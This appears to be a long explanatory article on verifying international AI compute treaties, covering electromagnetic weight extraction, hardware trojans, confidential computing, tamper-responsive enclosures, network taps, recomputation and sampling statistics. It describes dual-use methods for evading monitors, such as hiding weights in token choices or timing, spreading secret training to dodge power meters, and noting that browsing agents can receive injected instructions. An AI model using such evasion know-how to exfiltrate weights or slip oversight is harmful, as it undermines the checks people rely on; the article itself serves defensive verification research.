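Horvath and colleagues ran the one-metre experiment on a language model, Llama 3.2 1B. They assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and searched for the eighth among 5,106 candidates. The correct value ranked first in one matrix, and fifth and twelfth in two others. They describe this as a proof of concept that is not yet practical. They see the main risk as being to companies that adapt a public model by adding a small set of secret weights, since a thief would need only those. Metal shielding would block the signal at one metre, but it would not stop a probe held against the chip.

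In a treaty, this method would be more useful against A's test questions than against weights. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes how electromagnetic signals can be used to recover prompts and output tokens from language models on small devices. B could put a probe beside its own GPU during A's test, and no attestation would reveal it. Running the test in a closed room with A's inspectors present would be a better defence than any software change.

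B would also have reason to watch the inspectors. In the Kraken experiments, the signal from the RTX 4090 clearly showed how many tokens the model had generated. An inspector with a hidden antenna could learn how busy B's machines were, although that information is far less valuable than the weights.

### Inspecting a chip means destroying it

A could use the same instruments to check whether the processors in B's data centre match the design both states have agreed to trust, in case someone at the factory might have added a hardware trojan, a malicious change to the circuit. The inspector grinds or etches away part of the chip, photographs the circuits with an electron microscope and compares the images with the design files. This destroys the chip, so A can inspect only a sample and has to infer whether the other chips match the design.

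One sample could be enough to find an alteration present in every processor, but if only 100 of 10,000 had it, A could easily pick only unaltered ones. The chance that *n* randomly chosen chips are all unaltered is about 0.99ⁿ. This chance is about 61% with 50 chips, and A would have to destroy about 300 to reduce it to 5%. Even then, B could install altered chips after the test unless the treaty prevented it.

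X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but according to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), it has so far needed a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator, to show enough detail. Infrared imaging also leaves the chip intact but shows too little detail.

Dorschel and colleagues asked what an electron microscope would miss even after the chip is destroyed. Designers build most digital circuits from a library of standard cells, each with one simple job. An inverter, for example, turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, while a buffer leaves the value unchanged. An attacker who swaps one for the other reverses a signal without changing any wiring. The team used images of four chips to compare the patterns of vertical connections in pairs of equal-width cells.

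| Process | Pairs with different functions but identical patterns | Average similarity of all pairs, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 1 | 0.35 |
| 65 nm | None, but the closest pair scored 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 40 nm | 1 | 0.37 |
| 28 nm | 5 | 0.50 |

To show what an attacker could do with these pairs, the team altered the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, or three in the 65-nanometre version, made the circuit that checks a program's permissions approve everything. Any program could then read secrets in protected memory. The team simulated the altered design but did not manufacture it.

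Sharper images of the same layer would not solve this problem, because the connections are in the same places. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse on smaller processes, though the newest chip they had was a single 28-nanometre one. AI accelerators use processes several generations newer.

New designs can fix this by leaving out the nine ambiguous cell types. When the team redesigned the 28-nanometre processor this way, the chip's area grew by only 0.013%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell in the design. Two states that commissioned their own security chip could require this change. It would not help with the GPUs they already own. To inspect those, they would also need design files that the manufacturer is unlikely to hand over.

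This remedy assumes that the attacker only swaps standard cells. A factory can also change the dopants, the impurities that determine how each part of a transistor conducts. The wrong dopant can leave a transistor permanently on or off while its shape and wiring are unchanged. Researchers first described such trojans in 2013. According to *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015), these trojans changed only 4 of the 32 transistors in a few memory elements and could pass the chip's built-in self-test.

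A small change to a processor could be enough to defeat attestation. If the change made the processor's random numbers predictable, anyone who knew about it could work out the one-time number used in a signature and from that, as in TEE.fail, the private key. The measurements and certificates would still look normal.

With special preparation, an electron microscope can reveal dopants, so it can in principle detect these trojans. But the 2015 paper calls finding them extremely difficult in practice on large modern chips, and Dorschel and colleagues expect uniform images of a whole chip to be costly. Inspectors could concentrate on the small part of the chip that holds the root secret and signs attestations. They would need to know where that part was and that no other circuit could reach the secret, which is easier to establish for a small separate security chip than for a GPU with tens of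 billions of transistors.

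## The Oxford plan: confidential computing inside inspected and guarded data centres

Most physical attacks on enclaves need time alone with the machine. Two states could therefore use the confidential-computing chips that companies already sell and rely on the building around them for much of the security. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2025) sets out such a plan. State B, the prover, keeps running its own data centre, where the chips produce a binding record of what they compute. A second data centre, on neutral territory and controlled by both states, checks that record. Both states inspect the hardware in both buildings, and cameras and sensors monitor it afterwards.

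In the first of the report's two versions of the plan, the record comes from the confidential chips, and in the second it comes from new devices on the data centre's network. Ideally, under either version, the computing would stay secret while its owner could still prove exactly and completely what took place. Harack and colleagues know of no system that achieves this, but they think existing hardware can come close.

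### One day's conversations, checked in a neutral country

The record consists of cryptographic commitments. To commit to a piece of data *x*, B's enclave picks a random number *r* and publishes

*c* = H(*r*, *x*)

where H is a hash function. State A, the verifier, can't work out *x* from *c*. B can't later present different data, because the hash wouldn't match. Without the random number, A could guess short pieces of data, such as a one-word answer, and compare the hashes.

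Suppose B's data centre runs the agreed chat model. Before the centre opens, A's inspectors compare the building with its plans, list the identity of every processor and watch B's technicians install the servers. When the servers start, A checks their attestations to confirm that they have loaded the agreed program.

A user then asks a question. The program answers it and records the prompt, the answer, the settings and the hash of the model's weights. It commits to this record and signs the commitment. B forwards the signed commitment to A, which receives only a short string of random-looking bytes. With 48-byte hashes, ten million conversations a day would produce 480 megabytes of commitments.

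Some days later, A picks a thousand of these commitments at random. B encrypts the matching records and sends them to the neutral data centre. A sends its secret tests there, such as a program that searches the records for help with building weapons. An enclave in the neutral building recomputes each hash to confirm that B has sent the true record, runs A's tests and sends both states the results. It then deletes the records and the tests.

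Checking every record would need a large second data centre, so A would probably rely on samples. As in the search for altered chips, a sample of 300 would very probably include a violation if 1% of the conversations broke the rules. If only one conversation in a million did, a sample of 1,000 would have only a 0.1% chance of including a violation. Sampling would show whether B had switched off the safety filter but would probably miss a single forbidden conversation.

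The same procedure works for training a model. B would commit to its code, its training data and the resulting weights, and the neutral data centre would test them. Harack and colleagues warn against using a chip's permanent secret as the encryption key for this work, because B may have to reveal the key inside the neutral building. They suggest that the enclave create a separate key for each workload.

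Tasks that use the internet are much harder to check because an AI agent that browses websites can receive instructions or send data out while it works. Harack and colleagues call the resulting problems "potentially unresolvable". Parties to a treaty might have to keep such agents out of the covered data centres or accept much weaker assurance about them.

Software may also be unable to decide whether a record breaks the rules. Harack and colleagues consider letting human assessors see parts of the record inside the neutral building. An assessor would send out one bit per judgment, perhaps by raising a flag that both states could see from outside. Nobody can erase a person's memory, so in extreme cases the assessor might have to live in isolation for years. Harack and colleagues doubt this would be workable in most situations.

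### Which assumptions each guard removes

In the earlier examples, A's test questions were at risk because the tests ran on B's machines. The Oxford plan moves the tests to the neutral data centre, where B can't freely fit a probe to the memory bus or hold an antenna against the GPU. This is probably the plan's biggest improvement over an enclave alone.

But the risk to B grows, because B's weights now have to leave its territory whenever A tests the model. If A tampered with the neutral machines, it could obtain the whole model. Both states would guard the building, and nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the memory without the other's consent, in case the host country seized the site. Harack and colleagues suggest several neutral sites in different countries, so that no single host could threaten to stop the checks.

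| Guard | Assumption it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection at installation | That the attested chip is in the declared building with nothing attached to it | Keys copied earlier and alterations inside the chip |
| Cameras and sensors | That nobody fits a probe between inspections | Attacks by software, and by technicians during repairs |
| Regular signals from each chip | That B leaves the listed chips in place | A copied key that answers in the chip's place |
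| Commitments | That B hands over the original records | Work that B never committed to |
| Controlled network connections | That B can't freely send secret results out | Data hidden in permitted messages |
| Neutral data centre | That B won't attack machines holding A's questions | The chip maker, the host country and attacks by either guard |

The third guard works by challenge and response. A sends each chip a random number every few seconds, and the chip signs it with its secret key. If B removes a chip to work on it in a laboratory, the replies stop. But if B has already copied the key, it could answer from another computer.

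Software attacks on the root secret are the most serious gap. On camera, BadFuse would look like a server restarting. A would have to exclude chips with a known flaw of this kind and obtain the others before B had unsupervised access to them. Harack and colleagues suggest verifying the supply chain and installing the chips in front of inspectors. This would be much easier with new servers than with those B has owned for years.

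After the first thorough inspection, inspectors would return at random times, when A suspected a violation, and when B wanted to change or repair hardware. Repairs might keep them busy. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. At the same rate, a 10,000-GPU data centre would have about five interruptions a day. Not all would require opening a server, but A would probably need staff living nearby.

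The sensors could include infrared cameras, microphones, radar and accelerometers. Harack and colleagues argue that most tamper-evident devices would reveal nothing about B's computing, although some sensors would. They note that power readings taken a thousand times a second can leak data from a GPU even when it runs in confidential mode. B could instead give A power readings averaged over longer periods, or send the detailed readings to the neutral data centre for analysis.

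The neutral data centre is the least certain part of the plan. According to Harack and colleagues, no civilian AI data centre is believed to be able to withstand a serious attack by a capable state, and letting two rivals inspect the neutral one makes it harder to secure. Unlike a commercial data centre, however, it only has to run tests, so it could be small and possibly cut off from outside networks. Harack and colleagues call its feasibility "a major crux for the future of AI verification".

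### A sealed box that destroys its own keys

Safeguards can also be built around the AI chips themselves. *Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, is a proposal to seal AI chips in boxes with a small processor that checks how they are used. This guarantee processor would have an open design that both states could examine. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the processor could certify that a training run stayed below an agreed number of operations without revealing the exact number.

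The box must detect attempts to open it. Petrie and Aarne describe a thin conductor that winds through its walls. Drilling or cutting the wall changes the conductor's electrical resistance or its capacitance (its ability to hold charge), and a sensor detects the change within about a millisecond. Radio waves inside the box can also reveal an intruding object, though researchers had tested a prototype of this method only with metal probes. Other sensors would detect lasers, radiation, sudden temperature changes and disturbances in the supply voltage. A battery would keep them working if B cut the power.

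When the sensors detect an attack, the box erases its secrets, including the key that signs its claims. It could also destroy the AI chip by burning thousands of tiny fuses, releasing a high voltage from capacitors, or igniting a thin layer of explosive-like material. B would worry that A might set this off remotely, so the proposal isolates the alarm and its response from the guarantee processor and from any outside signal.

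A simpler design uses a physically unclonable function and needs no battery. The box would derive its key from the exact electrical properties of its own walls, so breaking the walls would destroy the key. But measuring the walls can take seconds, which gives a fast attacker time to act. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining this method with active sensors.

Cooling makes these boxes much harder to build for AI chips than for bank security modules. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and air or liquid has to carry it out through the walls. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the air openings with metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a probe. Nobody may open a box for repairs, so it has to contain spare chips or go out of use when a chip fails. A box that held a whole rack would be easier to cool and quicker to design, but one successful break-in would expose all its chips.

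If the Oxford plan used such boxes, they would have to enclose the host processors and their memory as well as the GPUs. Otherwise, B could attach a TEE.fail-style probe to the memory bus and forge the host's report.

Petrie and Aarne include ordinary enclaves among seven technical options. Enclaves are attractive because they need only new software on existing machines, but Petrie and Aarne judge them probably insecure against sophisticated attackers with unrestricted physical access. They also point out that an enclave can document a program without preventing the owner from running another one elsewhere on the machine. They think enclaves could serve while engineers develop more trustworthy hardware, particularly in combination with seals, extra sensors and national intelligence.

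A guarantee processor avoids some of these weaknesses. It is simpler than a server processor, so outsiders can check it more thoroughly. In the design that Petrie and Aarne favour, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, so B can't send the accelerator work that bypasses it. However, their estimates imply that AI chips with built-in protection would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace those without it in advanced AI development. Adding separate parts to existing machines would be faster but easier to undo.

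### How much security is enough

Petrie and Aarne, writing in April 2025, think that state attackers can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per enclosure. Only four devices on sale at the time had the top rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but someone had broken an older IBM device.

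The Oxford plan argues that imperfect protection is enough if it makes cheating so difficult, and so likely to be detected, that most states would choose not to cheat. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, which it says made secret violations harder through surprise inspections. This is a poor example, because the convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The principle is still sensible, but it works only if detection is likely in practice.

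Ansari reaches a similar standard by comparing three kinds of attacker: companies, well-funded groups and states. A state can edit or probe a chip in a laboratory, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands of chips one by one. He worries more about a backdoor inserted at the factory that ends up in every chip. He therefore settles for tamper evidence for individual chips, modelled on nuclear inspections.

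This reasoning works better for chips that B must physically alter than for keys that B can copy by software, as in BadFuse. Similarly, Petrie and Aarne argue that stealing data may require breaking into only one device, while escaping limits on computing may require breaking into thousands.

Tamper evidence and tamper response therefore suit different purposes. If A wants to know whether B ran the agreed program last month, a broken seal is useful even if A finds it a week later, because A can stop trusting that server's reports. But finding a broken seal doesn't undo the theft of weights or test questions, so machines that hold the other side's secrets need a box that erases those secrets as soon as someone tampers with it. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, and this seems right for records of past computing, provided inspectors check the seals often.

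### When the second virtual machine is not idle

Even if all these guards work as intended, one virtual machine can commit honestly to every answer while a second on the same server trains a forbidden model undetected.

With 1% of 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, B could reach the threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty in under four months:

100 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations a second
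10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds ≈ 116 days

Petrie and Aarne put an H100's peak at about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, which would cut the time in half, to 58 days. Real training runs use only part of a chip's peak speed. At 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second, B would need about 290 days. If the treaty instead used 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, the run would take more than three years even at the full 10¹⁵ operations a second. A strict threshold therefore makes completeness far harder to check.

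*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, treats undeclared computing as a separate problem from checking what a state declares. It covers the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so a hundred hidden GPUs would fall below its scope. Even if all its proposed methods worked, they might not be precise enough for a threshold as low as MIRI's.

A can make the second virtual machine less useful by requiring that all eight GPUs in each server belong to the agreed virtual machine. The second machine would then have only the host's ordinary processor cores. To use the GPUs, B would have to shut down the agreed program, which would stop its regular signals to A. B might blame a hardware fault. A hundred GPUs fit into 13 servers, so B could hide the training run by claiming that about a dozen of its 1,250 servers were always broken. A treaty should therefore require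 B to disconnect any server that stops signalling from power until an inspector has looked at it.

Restricting the network also helps, because B can't use a secretly trained model elsewhere unless its weights leave the building. Harack and colleagues describe a boundary that encrypts outgoing files with keys from both states, so neither can read them alone. But answers to users have to remain readable, and a hidden program could conceal data in them.

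Suppose the secret model takes up 70 gigabytes and the data centre sends out ten million answers a day. If B could hide 8 bits in the timing of each answer, removing the weights would take about 19 years. If it could hide one bit in the choice of each token, with 500 tokens per answer, it would take 112 days. A could detect the second method by fixing the random seed in the agreed program and recomputing some answers, because the altered tokens would not match. But the boundary would not stop B from using the secret model inside the data centre.

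### Recomputation, memory challenges and power

Recomputation means running part of the declared work again on a trusted machine and comparing the results. It catches B if B used a different model from the one it declared. It doesn't directly find work that B left out, since there is nothing to recompute, but it can show how long the declared work should have taken. If B declares work that needs 9,000 GPUs but keeps 10,000 running, A can ask what the other 1,000 were doing.

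B's simplest answer would be to declare a program that is deliberately slow or repeats calculations, and use the time saved for secret work. Baker and colleagues list detecting such code as an unsolved research problem, along with predicting how fast a given workload should run. The two runs may also differ slightly because GPUs can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A would have to allow for these differences, but not so much that B could hide a change.

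A memory challenge tests whether a GPU has room for a second model. A sends random data that fills all the memory the agreed program doesn't need, then quickly asks for a hash of the data combined with a fresh number. B can answer in time only if the data is in memory, which leaves no room for a secret model's weights. The data has to be truly random, because if A sent a short seed from which the GPU generated the rest, B could store only the seed and regenerate the data when asked.

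The challenge shows only what is in the memory at that moment, so B could move the secret model to the host's memory beforehand and bring it back afterwards. At the speed that Asad and Grunseid measured outside confidential mode, 100 gigabytes would return to the GPU in about two seconds. A would have to challenge the host's memory and local disks at the same time, or repeat the challenge so often that the secret training made little progress. A would also have to deliver 800 terabytes of data to fill the 80 gigabytes of memory on each of 10,000 H100s. A device inside the building could supply this more easily than a long-distance connection.

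Power meters are a useful independent check because they don't depend on any chip's key or on B's software. At 1,200 watts each, a hundred B200s draw 120 kilowatts. One meter for the whole building might not reveal that load, because all the building's chips would together draw 12 megawatts at full load and normal demand could easily vary by more than 1%. A meter on each server would immediately show that a supposedly broken machine was working.

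B could respond by spreading the secret work across all the servers so that each used only about 1% more power. To detect this, A would need to predict the power use of the declared work to within 1%. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring raises false alarms when used to detect AI training. Classifiers that recognise training from power and network use have reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has tested them systematically against an operator trying to deceive them.

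| Check | Secret work it can reveal | How B might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | A different model, or far more running time than the declared work needs | Declare inefficient code |
| Memory challenge | A second model stored on the GPU | Move the model out and back between tests |
| Power meter on each server | Use of machines declared idle or broken | Spread the work thinly across all servers |

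Evading one check can make another harder to evade. Work spread thinly over 1,250 servers needs memory on all of them, where a challenge may find it, and sends more traffic between them. Work concentrated on a few servers escapes most memory challenges but shows up on their power meters. A state using all three checks could probably detect a secret run that took a tenth of the data centre, but there is no published evidence that it could detect one that took 1%.

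None of this covers chips outside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that as violations require less computing, finding hidden chips is the first part of verification to become intractable. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hundred B200s use roughly an eightieth of that power, counting only the chips, and could fit into an ordinary office building. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite Epoch AI, a research group that used public sources to locate data centres housing only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it traced most of the rest to an owner.

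B might therefore find it easier to cheat with a hundred unlisted GPUs elsewhere than to deceive the guards in a monitored building. If so, money might be better spent on tracking chips from the factory than on reducing the last 1% of uncertainty inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible because so few companies make the key parts. But tracking would work best for new chips and could miss chips B hid before the treaty.

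### Whether the technology is ready for a treaty

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They are most optimistic about equipment that both states can examine closely and least certain about security against highly capable attackers. They acknowledge that confidential computing may not be robust enough for agreements between states.

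Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the chips, and expect that checks built into them or into attached devices could be circumvented until research has made substantial progress. They propose adding whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence gathering, which need little new technology. How well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and a secret run on a hundred GPUs might need only a small team.

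Scher and Thiergart also plan for an attack by a state. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compare eight proposals, describe Scher and Thiergart's as combining on-chip checks with inspectors, cameras, external measuring devices and recomputation. The Oxford plan and Baker and colleagues' plan also combine on-chip checks with inspectors and cameras, so none of the three relies on an enclave alone.

Ansari rates enclave attestation for governing AI as "requires R&D", meaning it is technically plausible but has no working prototype suitable for the purpose. One of his reasons was that confidential computing could not yet cover several GPUs, which is out of date because Asad and Grunseid have since run models across eight. His concern about physical attacks still stands. He rates on-site inspection as ready now, though it needs many people and can't provide continuous monitoring. For new on-chip mechanisms,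 he cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years for the chips to become common.

These assessments differ more in tone than in substance. They all allow for enclaves in a treaty, but none describes today's enclaves as sufficient against a state that owns the machines. The Oxford plan's inspections could begin with current technology, and two states could build a small neutral data centre as a trial before trusting it with their most valuable secrets.

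Talks between governments have not reached this level of detail. The debate over slowing AI development grew in 2026, with the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July and an essay in September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called for outside evaluators inside AI companies. Axios reported later in September that the United States and China had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the US government also announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. The next exchange is due by November. An incident channel would let the two governments warn each other of an accident, but not inspect each other's data centres. According to the Associated Press, six American technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September that provides for external auditors, but it is voluntary and covers companies rather than states.

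## The MIRI design: verification without a chip that both sides trust

Even with guards, the first version of the Oxford plan takes its record from chips that state B owns and an American company designed. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya (2026) advises researchers to stop looking for a processor that two rival states can both trust. The paper is a draft from MIRI, the group whose proposed treaty has the strict training threshold, and Cankaya asks experts to point out mistakes in it.

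Proving that a chip has no hidden flaw is much harder than finding one, and a factory can alter transistors in ways that even an electron microscope may miss. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

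In the MIRI design, each side relies only on its own computers and checks what the other side's machines send out. The only parts that both sides must trust contain no digital logic. They are mostly glass fibres and metal walls, which either side can examine in a laboratory.

### From a user's question to a verdict

Suppose a user sends a question to the chat model in B's data centre. The question and answer travel over the same network link, where A has fitted a network tap, a device that copies passing traffic. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets, computes a hash of each group and sends out only the hashes. It doesn't identify where one answer ends and the next begins. Its circuits have a fixed function and run no software, which leaves an attacker little to exploit.

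The hashes work as commitments, as in the Oxford plan, but A's tap computes them directly from the traffic. B therefore can't leave out an answer that crossed the link, and a stolen attestation key wouldn't help it commit to a false answer. B keeps the plain traffic and a list of which hashes belong to which answers.

Later, A picks some hashes at random and sends them to an isolated room inside B's data centre. B supplies the matching records and the details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the model version. The room contains at least three small computer clusters with different hardware and software, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. Each cluster hashes the records, compares the hashes with A's list and runs the model again on the same prompt. It then checks whether the rules were followed, for instance whether the model is on the approved list.

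The clusters compare their verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. This stops A's cluster from leaking B's weights through the verdict and B's cluster from hiding a violation, because in either case the other cluster's verdict would differ. If the clusters find no violation, the room sends out little more than the hashes that A asked about.

| Problem in the room | Consequence |
|---|---|
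| B has no record that matches the hash | B fails the check |
| The repeated calculation gives a different answer | The states investigate whether B lied or something malfunctioned |
| The clusters disagree | No verdict leaves, and the states investigate |

A may have no fast AI chips that it trusts. Cankaya proposes pairing an ordinary GPU with a small, simple device that A does trust. The device gives the GPU the prompt and the model but withholds the answer that B claims to have produced. A doctored GPU can't copy an answer it hasn't received, so it has to do the calculation, and the device only has to compare the GPU's result with B's. But B supplies the prompt and might try to hide the expected answer in it, so A should use GPUs that B has never handled.

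### How glass replaces a trusted chip

An optical fibre carries data as light, and a splitter sends part of that light down a second fibre. The simplest splitter is two glass cores fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. When A's tap sends out a hash, a splitter gives B a copy. B computes a hash from its stored traffic and compares the two. If the tap sent out part of a prompt instead of a hash, B would notice the mismatch.

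Even correct hashes could carry a hidden message if A's tap delayed some of them slightly or varied the colour of the light. The hashes therefore pass through a relay that B controls. The relay converts the light to an electrical signal and then into new light, which removes any variations in the original light. It also sends the hashes on in batches or at random times, which removes the pattern of delays.

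B's relay could alter the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to A's device, which compares it with the hashes it sent. The tap adds no timestamps, because the last digits of a precise timestamp could carry data that nobody can check. Instead, A and B each record when a hash arrives.

The link that carries A's requests into the room must not carry anything out, so it includes an optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction. A's end also has a laser but no light detector, and the room's end has a detector but no laser. B can use splitters to watch for light travelling the wrong way.

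### The network gateway from Oxford

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, describes an earlier design that covers the network link in more detail. It proposes a gateway that hashes all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The design is also meant to stop B from smuggling out the results of secret work.

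Every network packet has a header, and the sender can choose some of its contents, such as the number from which a connection starts counting. B could hide a few bits of a secret model in each choice. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers, because predictable ones would help hackers take over connections. But whoever picked the random numbers could hide a message in them, so the two states generate them together. Each state's device commits to a number, and then both reveal their numbers. The result has a 1 wherever the two differ:

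| | Bits |
|---|---|
| A's number | 1011 |
| B's number | 0110 |
| Result | 1101 |

Neither state can steer the result, because each has to commit to its number before seeing the other's. The gateway also releases packets on a fixed schedule to remove messages hidden in their timing.

The gateway can't clean the answers themselves. Small rounding differences between GPUs leave some doubt about which token the model should have chosen, and B can hide data within that doubt. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, that makes

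200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second

which is enough to remove a one-terabyte model in under three days. A 10,000-GPU data centre would need about 46 days. These are worst cases, in which every GPU is busy and B controls all the answers, but they show why the design needs exact recomputation.

B worries that A could guess the content behind any hash that covers only a single token, because the hashes, unlike the commitments in the Oxford plan, contain no secret random number. The remedy is to hash longer stretches of traffic, for instance 100 packets at a time.

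Storing the plain traffic is affordable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 GPUs would produce at most 1,260 petabytes of output a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

### A cheater who must never be caught

Neither paper claims to make cheating impossible. Both concentrate on making it hard to hide, and the MIRI paper explicitly assumes a covert adversary, a term it takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such a state will exploit any gap, but only if it expects to stay hidden. It has no reason to cheat if

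chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If B would lose twenty times as much by being caught as it could gain by cheating, any chance of detection above 5% should be enough to deter it. In computer security, the defender usually has to stop every attack. Here, B has to get past every check every time, so each additional check makes cheating riskier.

The argument assumes that the penalty would deter B, but B might accept almost any penalty if it believed that a few months of secret training would give it a decisive lead. Cankaya also concedes that B could practise its attacks on a secret copy of the whole system. The argument is weaker for protecting B's weights than for protecting the treaty, because A would need to steal the weights only once. Cankaya therefore tolerates a small leak from B's servers but practically none from the room where A's computers handle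 B's weights.

Since a covert cheater has to avoid being caught even once, A can check a random sample of the records. Suppose a fraction *f* of B's records is false. As in the search for altered chips, *n* independently drawn records are all honest with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, so A detects the cheating with a probability of about 95%.

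| Records checked | Chance of detection if 1% are false | Chance of detection if 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Practically 100% | 95% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so 300 checks are as informative about ten million conversations as about ten thousand. Checks also add up over time, so if B falsified 0.1% of all records and A checked 300 a day, A would have a 95% chance of finding out within ten days.

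The formula holds only if A recognises every false record it draws. If A's tests missed half of them, 300 checks would have only a 78% chance of detecting a 1% rate of cheating. B must also commit to its records before it learns which ones A will choose.

Sampling could even make zero-knowledge proofs practical, although they are slow. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a proof system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 300 proofs would take 67 GPU-hours, which is little for a data centre. A would no longer need computers that handle B's data, so the design could drop the isolated room. But zkLLM reveals the model's architecture, and it calculates with whole numbers, so it doesn't exactly reproduce a GPU's rounding. Cankaya keeps such proofs as a second option until they improve.

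### Guards, walls and jammers

The taps are useless if B can send data around them. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys ways to do this. In one experiment, researchers used ordinary memory chips as a radio transmitter and sent 100,000 bits a second through a concrete wall. Power cables, cooling pipes and sound travelling through steel can carry data too.

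The proposed defence is to put metal enclosures around the racks, filter the power lines and drown any remaining signals in noise. It relies on a standard result from information theory:

C = W × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the highest possible data rate in bits per second, W is the range of frequencies available in hertz, S is the strength of the signal and N is the strength of the noise. Suppose a power filter lets through a range of 10,000 hertz. If the signal is as strong as the noise, the cable can carry up to 10,000 bits per second. If A makes the noise a hundred times stronger than the signal, the limit falls to about 144 bits per second.

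MIRI aims to limit such leaks to a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, a 70-billion-parameter model would take more than three years to leak. The parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price. These figures come from a three-week study, not a prototype.

They also leave out guards and inspections. To find a well-hidden transmitter, inspectors may have to take racks apart and destroy them. In a 10,000-GPU data centre with 139 racks, destroying a sample of ten would remove 7% of the machines and cost $40 million at MIRI's price of $4 million a rack. That cost is about fifteen times the highest estimate for all the protective parts. B is unlikely to agree to this often.

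### Repeating a calculation exactly

To compare results exactly, A has to deal with the rounding differences that come from adding the same numbers in a different order. If a computer keeps only four digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,001. The order on a GPU depends partly on how many requests it processes together.

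*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes software that reproduces a language model's output bit for bit for several types of NVIDIA GPU, without running on the same type of GPU. B doesn't have to slow its service down, but it must log the chip type, the exact weights, the software versions, how it splits the model across chips and the size of each batch of requests. It must also avoid operations whose order changes unpredictably from run to run. The software is an early version and isn't optimised for speed.

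*Signed but Steerable* (2026) also supports the basic claim, with tests of models that turn text into lists of numbers. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size or the type of processor often changed them slightly. With one method of rounding numbers to 8 bits, the results also depended on what else was in the batch. For such a model, knowing the batch size would not be enough to reproduce the results, so B would have to keep every batch together.

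### False alarms

A failed check doesn't prove that B cheated, because a hardware fault or a bug in the checking software could also cause it. Suppose one genuine record in a thousand fails because of such faults. If A checked 1,000 records a day, it would get about one false alarm daily, and the treaty would soon collapse if A treated every failure as a violation. B could also falsify another 0.1% of its records and blame the same faults.

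Cankaya proposes testing the system in advance to learn which errors are normal. The states would also agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end in a finding of either error or malice. The paper doesn't specify what these investigations would involve. A could also raise false alarms on purpose by having its cluster disagree, which would reveal one bit of B's data each time, so the states would need to limit how often this may happen.

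### Computing that never crosses a tap

In the standard design, the taps cover only the links between a group of servers and the outside. Inside the group, GPUs exchange far more data, and tapping those links would be expensive. B could therefore train a secret model inside the group as long as it sent little out. It could also bring in data disguised as users' prompts, which the gateway doesn't restrict. For large training runs, A would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap the internal links, and engineers haven't yet shown that they can tap internal links quickly and affordably.

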